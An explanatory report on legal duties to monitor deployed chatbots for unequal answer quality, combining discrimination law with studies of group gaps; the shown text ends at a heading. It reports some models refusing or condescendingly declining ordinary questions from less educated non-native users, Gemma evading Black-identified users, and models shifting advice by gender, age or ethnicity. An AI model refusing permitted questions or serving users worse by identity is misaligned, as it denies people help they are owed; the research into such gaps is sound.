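# Regulatory duties to monitor deployed language models for unequal service quality

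## What unequal answer quality means, and the legal terms for it

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes answers to questions in ordinary language. Shops, tax-software companies, schools and city governments run chatbots on such models, and the answers can be better for some groups of users than for others. Some laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom forbid this difference in certain settings, while others require companies to look for it or only allow them to look.

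*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) records how Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, answered two wordings of the same question about the same jacket. When asked "is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus gave the fabric and the care instructions. It replied with links to other jackets when the question was "this here jacket machine washable?", which follows the grammar of African American English.

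The jacket example is a small instance of a *quality gap*, a difference between groups of users in how often a system's answers are correct, complete, or given at all. Researchers often call much the same thing a "quality-of-service harm". The most obvious form is a wrong answer, but the chatbot may also refuse, ask the user to rephrase, or claim to have no access to the information. Whether a refusal is a fault depends on the chatbot's purpose. Harvey and colleagues point out that a shop's chatbot fails when it won't answer a direct question, while a tutoring chatbot may have instructions not to give the solution away.

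Tone is harder to classify. Harvey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers wrote to two OpenAI models in ten varieties of English and had native speakers judge the replies. The replies to the less prestigious varieties contained more stereotyping and condescension. A condescending answer can still be correct, so it falls under the definition above only when it also tells the user less, for example by being vaguer or leaving out a step. Finally, a user may get several true statements and still fail at the task, or need six messages where another user needed two.

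### Two sources of a gap

A model can give some users worse answers because it reacts to a sign of who they are, such as a name or a mention of a religion. It can also do so without reacting to identity, because it handles some users' language or subject matter less well.

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) tests how language models respond to identity alone, although the people affected were described in the text and were not its readers. The researchers generated 250 résumés for a social-work job, each in four versions that differed only in the name and email address, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Small language models summarised the résumés, and a larger model played the hiring manager and read the summaries. With one of the summarising models, Llama-2-7B, the gap in interview rates between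 the best-off and worst-off groups was 5.2 percentage points. When the researchers hid the names from the summariser and added them back only for the hiring manager, the gap fell to 2 points. Most of it therefore seems to have come from the way the summariser wrote about people with different names. The models were small and are now old, and no human made any of the decisions, so the results are weak evidence about a current product, but the same method can still be used to test one.

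Poor handling of language has a different origin. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to how training text is collected and filtered, which over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. Safety filters can make this worse. According to Harvey and colleagues, filters that remove harmful text from training data disproportionately flag writing by or about minorities, which leaves the model with less of it to learn from. Gaps in subject matter also affect some groups more than others. If the training data contains little about the inheritance rules of a minority religion, for example, the model will answer questions about them badly whoever asks, but the people who ask will mostly belong to that religion.

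These two sources require different tests. A *counterfactual test* puts the same question to the system twice and changes only the signal of the user's identity. It detects a reaction to a name well, but it cannot detect the inheritance problem, because the answer is equally bad under every name. For that, a company needs *observational monitoring*, which compares the answers that real users of different groups received to their own questions. Its results are ambiguous because some groups may have asked harder questions than others.

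Dialect belongs to both sources, because it signals who is writing and is also the language the model has to parse. In the Rufus audit, the failures clustered on questions that leave out the verb "to be", which suggests trouble with grammar more than a reaction to race. Harvey and colleagues used software to turn their questions into dialect. They warn that such a test gives evidence of bias against text in African American English, and that only prompts from human writers could count as evidence of bias against Black Americans.

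### Treatment, impact and their European counterparts

Discrimination law has two categories that match the two technical sources only roughly. Both depend on a *protected characteristic*, a trait such as race, sex, disability or national origin on which a given law forbids discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others and is not adequately justified.

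A disparate-impact case in the United States has three steps. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates them with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall.

1. The applicants identify a specific practice, here the height rule, and show that it causes a substantial disparity. It excludes far more women than men.
2. The employer justifies the practice. Workers have to reach the top shelves.
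3. The applicants can still win by showing a *less discriminatory alternative*, which is another practice that serves the same legitimate aim with a smaller disparity. The employer could buy step stools.

A disparity alone therefore does not establish unlawful discrimination, as the US Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows. New Haven, Connecticut, held an examination for promotion to fire lieutenant. It was passed by 25 of 43 white candidates, 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates, or about 58, 32 and 20 percent. Federal employment regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's as evidence of disparate impact, and the Black candidates' rate was about 54 percent of the white candidates'. The city feared a lawsuit and threw the results out. Firefighters who had passed then sued and won. The Court accepted that the disparity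 was large enough to open a case, but it found no strong evidence that the examination was unrelated to the job or that the city had turned down an equally valid alternative. It held that discarding the results because of the race of those who did well was itself disparate treatment. A company that finds a quality gap is in a similar position. The gap is evidence for only the first step of a case, and a repair that sorts users by race carries its own legal risk.

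Of the two sources of a gap, poor handling of a dialect looks like disparate impact, though not all statutes allow such claims. Worse answers to people with certain names look more like disparate treatment, but they don't fit that category exactly. The Congressional Research Service describes disparate treatment as intentional, and it isn't clear whose intention a model's behavior would reflect. Zollo and colleagues explain that, for algorithms, lawyers often take the rule against disparate treatment to mean that the protected characteristic must not be a direct input to the decision. But a chatbot can infer a user's likely ethnicity from a name even if nobody entered ethnicity as a variable.

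The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate impact. In June 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced a legal opinion addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. Under the opinion, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, which makes the second step much easier to pass. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employment statute, or end claims by private parties or under state law.

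European law makes a similar distinction under other names. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, which concerns racial and ethnic origin, defines *direct discrimination* as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of that origin. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". Section 19 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* applies a closely related test to race and other protected characteristics.

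The European definitions differ from the American ones in ways that matter for chatbots. Direct discrimination depends on the grounds for the treatment, and the directive's definition does not mention intent. There is no separate third step for considering less discriminatory alternatives. They are instead considered under the word "necessary", because a company will struggle to call a practice necessary if a less discriminatory one would work. The words "would put" mean that a claimant need not wait for the disadvantage to occur.

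### Four kinds of legal rule

People who ask whether the law "requires bias monitoring" often run together four different things.

A *ban on discriminating* makes a discriminatory result unlawful. The race directive, for example, bans discrimination in the supply of goods and services to the public, but it does not require a company to measure how its services perform for different groups. A company whose practice discriminates is in breach whether or not it checked for discrimination.

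An *express duty to monitor* makes it unlawful not to check for unequal outcomes. The clearest example is *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*, a rule from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. It requires a firm to regularly monitor the outcomes that retail customers receive, including from its customer support. The monitoring must enable the firm to identify whether any group of customers has different outcomes from another group with the same product, and the firm must take appropriate action if one group does worse. Because the rule applies to "any group", it is not limited to groups defined by protected characteristics. A bank that never checks breaks the rule even if all its customers get equally good answers. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) reports on a review of how firms carry out this monitoring.

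A *practical need to monitor in order to meet another duty* falls between these. Under the race directive, once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none. National rules may let the claimant use statistics for this. A company that has never compared the quality of its answers across groups will have little evidence to offer in response, although failing to make the comparison is not in itself a breach. The need is greater when a claim is more likely and the company would have more to explain.

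The last of the four is a *mere permission to process sensitive data*. To compare groups, a company has to know or guess who belongs to them, but European data protection law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnic origin and health. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes how detecting bias often involves the data that privacy law protects. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act eases this conflict by providing that providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process" such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) explains why the permission now also extends to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. High-risk providers also have an obligation to deal with bias, but for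 the others the permission itself creates no duty.

### Who is involved

Several parties contribute to a bad answer, and each sees a different part of it. The *developer* trains the model and can change its general behaviour, but may never see users' conversations with a customer's chatbot. The *business running the chatbot* writes its instructions and connects it to product pages or account records. It usually also holds the conversations, so it is the natural party to carry out observational monitoring. The EU AI Act divides its duties along a similar line, between "providers" and "deployers". In the United States, liability has traditionally fallen on the organisation that uses a system. Zollo and colleagues report one sign that this is shifting, a case in which a federal judge let a discrimination suit proceed against Workday, the company that developed a tool for screening job applicants.

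Users are badly placed to complain, because a shopper who gets a useless reply doesn't know that another phrasing would have produced a good one. The pattern appears only when someone compares many answers, which is a job for a regulator or an outside auditor. Outside auditors can often only question the chatbot, whereas the company's own staff can run thousands of questions automatically and know what standard the product is supposed to reach. Outsiders are freer to publish, but Harvey and colleagues concede that publication has limited force because the chatbot's owner has no obligation to respond.

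### Why older discrimination law fits answers awkwardly

Legislators wrote most discrimination law with decisions in mind, such as an employer rejecting an applicant or a bank refusing a loan, where the claimant can name what was lost. Zollo and colleagues call these allocative decisions and argue that existing law applies directly when a language model makes one, for instance by choosing whom to interview. It applies less directly when the model writes a summary that a manager reads before choosing. When a chatbot answers a question, there may be no decision about the user. A tenant who asks a landlord's chatbot how to report a broken boiler and gets a muddled reply may spend a week without heating, even though nobody has refused them anything.

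Abiri and Towfigh (2026) go further in *Epistemic Subordination*, arguing that discrimination law presupposes a specific decision, by a specific entity, on identifiable criteria, and that generative AI removes all three. The output is probabilistic. One company trains the model, another adapts it and a third deploys it. The criteria are billions of numerical parameters that nobody can examine one by one. A claimant who must point to a particular practice, as in the stockroom case, can therefore point only to the whole system.

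That seems right about the parameters but too pessimistic about what a claimant can challenge in practice. A business chooses which model to use, what instructions to give it and whether to keep it running, and a claimant could plausibly challenge any of those choices without examining the model's internals. A claimant can also point to a specific alternative. In the résumé experiment, Gemma-2-2B, another of the models considered, produced summaries of slightly lower measured quality, but the gap in interview rates stayed under 2 points. Zollo and colleagues suggest that an employer could have identified it as a less discriminatory alternative. It is harder to persuade a court, as the tenant must, that a worse answer is a loss of the kind the statute covers.

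## How large the gaps are in published tests

The gaps in published tests range from nothing measurable to more than 30 percentage points. Much of the variation comes from whether researchers changed what users said about themselves, how they wrote, which language they used, or which country they asked about. Few tests involved real people trying to get something done, and several used models from 2024.

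### What users say about themselves

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a model answers the same question differently after reading a short biography of the person asking. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and a language model wrote many of them. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ. Each model also answered the questions without a biography, as a baseline.

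On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers than at baseline. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy fell for less educated users, but GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance. Country of origin mattered less by itself. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians, while the other two models showed essentially no significant differences between American, Iranian and Chinese users.

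The most striking difference was in how often Claude 3 Opus refused to answer. It refused less educated non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, against 3.61 percent when no biography was given. GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B refused these users no more often than at baseline. When Claude refused a less educated user, the researchers judged the wording condescending, patronising or mocking in 43.74 percent of cases. Claude declined one question on the grounds that the terminology seemed too remote from life "in your small village". It gave other users the correct answer, so it could have answered these users too. The researchers suspect that human ratings used in training may have taught the model to refuse rather than risk a misleading answer.

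Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024. They concede that the set-up is unusual, since people rarely describe their schooling before asking about biology. They also acknowledge that machine-written biographies tend towards caricature, which may exaggerate the effect. They argue, however, that chatbots increasingly store personal details from earlier conversations, so a model may have something like a biography of the user even when the user has not just supplied one.

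A model can also infer a user's identity from how they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared this with stated identity in two small open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In some versions, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive. In others, the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

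Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the user who said he was Black than the one who said he was White. Of 1,743 failures, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, rather than refusals in the ordinary sense. The Black introduction produced 630 evasions, while the instruction in African American English produced only 116.

An introduction of any kind seems to have made Gemma evasive, and a Black one most of all. This is a simpler reading of the counts than Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that gets users past the model's safety training. Standard English with no introduction produced 95 evasions, slightly fewer than African American English did, and only Singaporean English, with 16, was clearly lower. The White and Singaporean introductions account for the remaining 848. The study also provides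 little evidence about correctness, because Haq and Saldías scored answers by their similarity to the original Wikipedia text, and the differences between groups were tiny.

People rarely tell a chatbot their race, so a company that tests only with stated identities could find a large gap that few of its users experience. Names are a more common signal of identity, and OpenAI found no significant difference in answer quality based on users' names in its own product.

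### Real people and simulated ones

The Rufus audit used software to produce its dialect questions, but for *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Participants dealt with a retail agent, a GPT-4o chatbot that could look up and change orders. Each participant received written instructions for four tasks, such as returning an item, from a pool of 18. A task succeeded only if the order database ended in exactly the right state and the agent had given the customer all the required information. Most groups had about 40 people.

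The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English (also called African American English). The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 percent against 33.4 percent, but the 33.4 percent figure comes from only 22 speakers and fewer than 90 conversations.

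The researchers found no significant differences between countries. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2 percent of the time with Indians, 43.7 percent with Nigerians and 43.5 percent with Kenyans, compared with 49.2 percent for young speakers of Standard American English. Groups of 40 are too small to rule out a gap of a few points, but these differences are much smaller than the one among older Americans.

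Of the published tests, this one is the closest to a customer's experience because it measures whether the order was right. The cause of the gap is less clear. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human users and traced 62.2 percent of the failures to the user, who might have misread the instructions or left something out, and 24.5 percent to the agent. The agent's mistake that differed most between groups was taking the right action with the wrong details, such as changing the wrong item. It did this in 39.0 percent of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2 percent with speakers of Standard American English. The agent may have misunderstood people, or they may have given it the wrong details. The breakdown of the 45 failures combines all the human users, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. All the speakers of the vernacular were also Black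 and everyone in the American comparison group was White, so the test can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race.

Companies often avoid the cost of recruiting people by having a second language model play the customer. To measure how well this works, Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks into six levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with real and simulated users at each level. They then averaged the sizes of these differences, giving more weight to levels with more conversations. The resulting error would be zero for a perfect simulation. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people under 35, it was 13.0 for Standard American English speakers, 18.9 for African American Vernacular English speakers, and 18.9 for Indian participants.

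The researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from levels at which simulated users had succeeded 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the time, so the simulated average was 50 percent. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded at almost exactly that rate, but the rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English was more than 10 points lower. A company that relied on simulated customers would have estimated the first group's average correctly but missed the second group's lower success rate.

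Simulated customers also behave differently from real ones. They used polite phrases such as "please" in 39.2 percent of their turns, against 19.9 percent for real people, and asked questions about twice as often. Changing the model that played the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent on the full set of 115 retail tasks.

Telling the simulator to write in dialect may not solve the problem. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three models with interviews and tweets by real speakers, and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. Recorded speech is a better source, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) takes its test material from interviews with speakers from several regions and generations.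 It notes that most earlier work used synthetic or tightly constrained text.

### How users write

Non-native speakers often use chatbots to make up for limited English, so it matters whether limited English also gets them worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested this with a dataset called FABLE. They took requests that real users had typed to chatbots in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English several times, at different levels of skill. The levels ran from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling, which produced 190,911 variants. The researchers gave 5,000 of these to 34 open-weight models and used a language model to grade the replies on a five-point scale. They also gave the grader a good translation of each request so that it could judge the reply against what the user had meant.

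For each aspect of fluency the researchers analysed, a one-point increase went with an answer that was 0.04 to 0.14 points better. By comparison, they associate a tenfold increase in model size with a gain of 0.21 points. Moving from the bottom to the top level on the most influential aspect would add about 0.4 points, as much as making the model a hundred times larger would add at that rate. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes into their replies, but they did mirror weak organisation and limited vocabulary, which is a disadvantage for someone who wants help with a job application.

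Part of this effect would also occur with a human assistant, who would do worse with a vague request. "Content", which measures how relevant and well developed the request is, had one of the strongest influences. When the researchers compared requests with closely matched meanings, content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, but organisation made almost no difference and better grammar went with slightly worse answers. The grader's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55). The study covers only writing tasks, first replies, and machine-made imitations of how Chinese speakers write English, so its figures are best taken as evidence that fluency matters and only a rough guide to how much.

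A changed answer to a medical or legal question could do more harm than an awkward paragraph. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether the answers of two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, varied with users' self-reported ethnicity, gender and age. The researchers took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added a fixed question to the end of each, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. The questions covered whether a symptom needed medical attention, the user's legal rights, eligibility for a government benefit, politically charged facts, and what salary to expect. The answers should not have depended on who was asking.

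In some of the five fields, answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit, and less likely to advise older people than younger people to see a doctor about the same symptom. Other differences favoured the group that one might expect to be disadvantaged. Most non-White users were more likely than White users to be told to seek medical attention, and Llama gave women more favourable legal answers than men.

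With thousands of conversations, the researchers could detect even slight differences, and they found them on more than half the questions. The average shifts by gender and ethnicity were small. They were at most two or three percentage points for a question that the model would otherwise answer "yes" half the time, and the largest difference in recommended salary was just over $400. For medicine and law, the researchers had also picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where any influence would show most. They measured consistency, not correctness, so the results do not show which group got better advice. The results also do not isolate the effect of style, because some people may have mentioned their identity outright in the earlier conversation.

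Other researchers have reported similar effects with more explicit demographic signals. *StabilityBench* (2026) cites studies in which demographic details changed how a model ranked patients by urgency, or how accessible its medical advice was. The differences were larger for people who belonged to more than one minority group.

### Languages and places

The evidence is more encouraging when models are asked the same questions in different languages. In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave several models 172 questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training, in Spanish and in English. GPT-6 Sol, tested in October 2026, answered 171 correctly in both languages. Smaller models did slightly better in English, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B and 4.1 for Qwen3-8B, but with so few questions both gaps could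 be due to chance.

GPT-6 Sol got nearly everything right, which left no room for a gap, so the result shows that it has no language problem with questions of this difficulty. Its score fell to 76.9 percent on a harder test of diagnosing patients from written case descriptions, which the researchers ran only in English. Spanish is also among the most common languages in models' training data, and an exam question in correct Spanish differs greatly from a worried patient's description of a sore hip.

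For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and professional exams in 86 countries, and translated each into English. The four commercial models scored higher in the original languages than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7 percent in the original languages and 71.2 percent in English, GPT-5.5 scored 77.5 and 71.3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74.5 and 70.2. Most open-weight models did better in English. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, scored 34.7 percent in the original languages and 47.0 percent in English.

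The higher scores in the local language may be partly due to the translation. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, and nobody checked all of the translations. Gemini scored 5.6 points higher in the local language even on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the answer is the same everywhere, which suggests that some questions lost meaning in translation. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that leading models generally struggle outside English. But they do not show that speakers of all 91 languages get equal service, because an average over so many languages can hide very poor results in a few.

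Subject matter causes models more difficulty than language does. All the models tested in *INCLUDE-2.0* did worse on facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk practices or regional cooking, than on widely documented facts about the same places. The commercial models dropped by an average of 14.5 points.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes more sharply. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about official statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. A model that has learned a figure but cannot handle Yorùbá will fail only in Yorùbá, while a model that never learned the figure will fail in every language.

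Lack of knowledge was the larger problem. Averaged over eight models, accuracy in English was about 50 percent for the United Kingdom and the United States but 20 percent for Nigeria. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered accuracy by a further 9 points. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66 and 79 percent on the British and American questions, but none exceeded 31 percent on the Nigerian ones in any language. The questions are less varied than their number suggests, since 81 of the Nigerian answers came from a single survey report. An AI grader marked the models' answers with no human check, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

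Like the inheritance-law example in the previous section, this gap falls mainly on the people most likely to ask, here Nigerians.

Chatbots that search the web can also be less accurate in some languages. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six regional BBC services and asked them in the language of the service, for a total of 2,100 questions. Accuracy averaged 91.3 percent for the United States and Canada, at least 88.9 percent for the Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish services, and 79.3 percent for Hindi. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Without GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, average accuracy rises to about 84 percent for Hindi and 92 to 95 percent for the other regions.

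The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but had trouble finding the right sources. Across all languages, more than 70 percent of errors arose because the chatbot retrieved the wrong source or nothing useful. When asked in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, the BBC's Hindi article listed Indians as 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10 to 12 percent, and the chatbot based its answer on the English sources.

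That example also shows a weakness in the scoring, because a figure that differs from the BBC's may still be correct. The questions also differed by region. The Hindi service carried more local, transport and education stories, which chatbots handle badly everywhere. Suzgun and colleagues found that comparing stories on the same topic reduced the Hindi gap but did not remove it.

### What improves with stronger models

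The gap between languages seems to shrink as models improve, at least for questions with a fixed correct answer. On the *NaijaFacts* test, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 gave 14 to 35 percent fewer correct answers about Nigeria in Yorùbá than in English, while three weaker models, Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3, gave 67 to 88 percent fewer. Size alone does not explain the improvement, since Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that larger open-weight models had a smaller gap between English and other languages.

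Much stronger models still lack knowledge about particular places. The leading systems in *NaijaFacts* were more than twice as accurate about Britain and America as about Nigeria. The Hindi news gap also appeared in chatbots that scored about 95 percent overall, although companies may have improved their search tools since February 2026.

Researchers have mostly not retested the gaps between groups of users, which matter most for discrimination law. The biography and retail studies used models from 2024, and the work on dialect, fluency and advice used open-weight models. We found no published test that compares user groups on GPT-6 Sol or another leading model of late 2026.

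Better models may not have closed these gaps. Accuracy gaps narrow almost automatically as scores approach 100 percent, but gaps in refusal rates may not. In the biography study, Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models available, produced the extra refusals, while the far smaller Llama 3-8B showed no such pattern. Gemma evaded questions that Qwen, a smaller model, always answered. Whether a model withholds an answer from some users seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it, and a new version can reintroduce the problem as easily as remove it.

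The gaps in the table use different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Comparison | Task | Gap | Models | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated non-native speakers and users with no biography | Multiple-choice questions | Refusals almost 11% against 3.61%, in one model of three | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Poole-Dayan and colleagues |
| Users who say they are Black and users who say they are White | Completing sentences | Refusals 7.5 points higher, in one model of two | Gemma 3 12B, 2025 | Haq and Saldías |
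| Speakers of African American Vernacular English and of Standard American English | Retail service | Success 39.4% against 50.6%; aged 55 and over, 33.4% against 52.1% | GPT-4o, 2024 | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Less and more fluent English | Writing requests | 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5 for each point of fluency | 34 open-weight models, tested 2026 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Users of different ethnicity, gender and age | Medical, legal, benefits, political and salary questions | Detectable on over half the questions in some fields, but small on average | Llama 3 70B, 2024; Qwen3 32B, 2025 | Kearney and colleagues |
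| Hindi and US and Canadian news | Questions on the day's news | Accuracy 79.3% against 91.3% | Six chatbots, tested February 2026 | Suzgun and colleagues |
| Nigerian and British or American statistics | Factual questions | At most 31% against 66 to 79% | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, tested 2026 | Afolabi and colleagues |
| 91 original languages and English translation | Exam questions | 3 to 9 points better in the original language | Four commercial models, tested 2026 | Romanou and colleagues |
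| Spanish and English | Rheumatology exam | None: 171 of 172 correct in both | GPT-6 Sol, tested October 2026 | Madrid-García and colleagues |

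## Whether United States anti-discrimination law covers a worse answer

The United States has no general federal law that forbids a business to serve some groups worse than others. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular settings, such as restaurants, contracts and federally funded programmes, and each protects its own list of groups. To decide whether one of them applies to a chatbot, a company has to ask who runs the chatbot, which users get the worse answers, whether the statute counts unintended effects, and who may sue. (Credit, housing and insurance have further rules of their own.)

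In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain has shops across the country and accepts payment from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Its website chatbot answers questions about refills, side effects and which medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot is right 95 percent of the time when customers write standard English and 85 percent of the time when they write African American English. Nobody at the company intended this gap or knows about it. A Black customer asks in African American English whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, gets a wrong answer and falls ill. She may have a negligence claim, which would not depend on her race. Whether she also has a discrimination claim depends on the statute.

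### Public accommodations

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles everyone to the "full and equal enjoyment" of public accommodations without discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin. It does not prohibit discrimination by sex or disability. It covers hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment, plus some businesses that share premises with one of these, but not most shops. Many drugstores in 1964 had a lunch counter, which could bring the whole shop under Title II, but a modern pharmacy without one is generally not covered.

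It is also unclear whether the Act covers a hotel chain's chatbot, because it refers to a "place" of public accommodation. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal court in Virginia ruled that internet chat rooms were not such places. Meer and Sekerka describe a newer suit, *Hasson v. Luminosity Gaming*, in which a player banned from an online gaming community's tournaments argues that the community is a place of public accommodation. The parties were still preparing their main motions in August 2025. It is easier to argue that the Act covers a hotel's chatbot than a free-standing online community, since guests use the chatbot to get services from a physical hotel. But courts have not settled whether Title II covers unintended effects, and private plaintiffs can win only an order to stop the discrimination, not damages.

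Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers many more businesses, explicitly including pharmacies. It protects only people with disabilities, so it doesn't help the customer who writes in dialect. It could help someone with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, who types short sentences with words missing and gets wrong answers as a result. That customer need not prove that the company intended harm or produce statistics about other people with aphasia. The ADA requires businesses to make reasonable changes to their practices and to provide the aids that people need to communicate effectively, within limits of cost and practicality.

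Courts disagree about whether the ADA covers websites. Seyfarth's *Minnesota District Court Says Web-Only Businesses Are Subject to Title III* reports that a federal judge applied the ADA to a business that exists only online. *Website Accessibility Under the ADA and Local Laws* (Reiter and Mazanec, 2026) reports that a California appeal court found the ADA does not cover such businesses. According to Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*, more courts than not have required businesses to make their websites accessible.

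The decision closest to the invented pharmacy is *Gil v. Winn-Dixie Stores* (2021), about a grocery chain whose website offered prescription refills and coupons. As Troutman Pepper Locke explains, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that only physical places are public accommodations, and that the website was not a barrier to the shops because the blind plaintiff could get the same services there in person. The court later withdrew the opinion because the dispute had become moot, though other judges still cite its reasoning. That reasoning fits a wrong answer badly, because a customer who gets a confident wrong answer, unlike one who can't use a website, has no reason to go to the shop and ask again.

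The Justice Department has had a Title III rule for websites on its agenda since 2022. By mid-2026 it had not proposed the rule, according to Disability World's *Title III and the web*, which also notes that private plaintiffs under Title III can recover legal fees but no damages.

### Contracts

Section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code, which dates back to the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. This includes an equal right to a contract's benefits and terms. An individual can sue any private business, online or offline, for damages without the caps that apply in employment cases. The statute covers discrimination based on race, including ancestry and ethnic characteristics, but not sex, religion or disability.

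The customer would first have to show rights under an existing or proposed contract, which the Supreme Court required in *Domino's Pizza v. McDonald* (2006). Someone whose prescription the pharmacy is filling therefore has a better claim than a visitor who asks the chatbot a question for free.

She would also have to prove intentional discrimination and show that race was a "but-for" cause of her loss. The second requirement comes from *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), in which a Black-owned media company alleged that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. The Court held that the plaintiff must show that the outcome would have been different if race had played no part, not just that race was one factor in the refusal.

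A counterfactual test addresses a similar question. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives Emily a correct answer and Lakisha a wrong one, with everything else the same, the name made the difference. The dialect gap is weaker evidence that race made the difference, because a white customer writing in the same dialect would also get the wrong answer, and a Black customer writing in standard English would get the right one. Even the result for names doesn't settle whether there was intent, since no person decided to treat Lakisha worse.

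If the company discovers the gap and does nothing, the discrimination is not automatically intentional. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case that courts also apply to discrimination statutes, the Supreme Court defined intent as acting "because of" an adverse effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A plaintiff would still use the company's inaction as evidence of intent.

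### Federally funded programmes and health care

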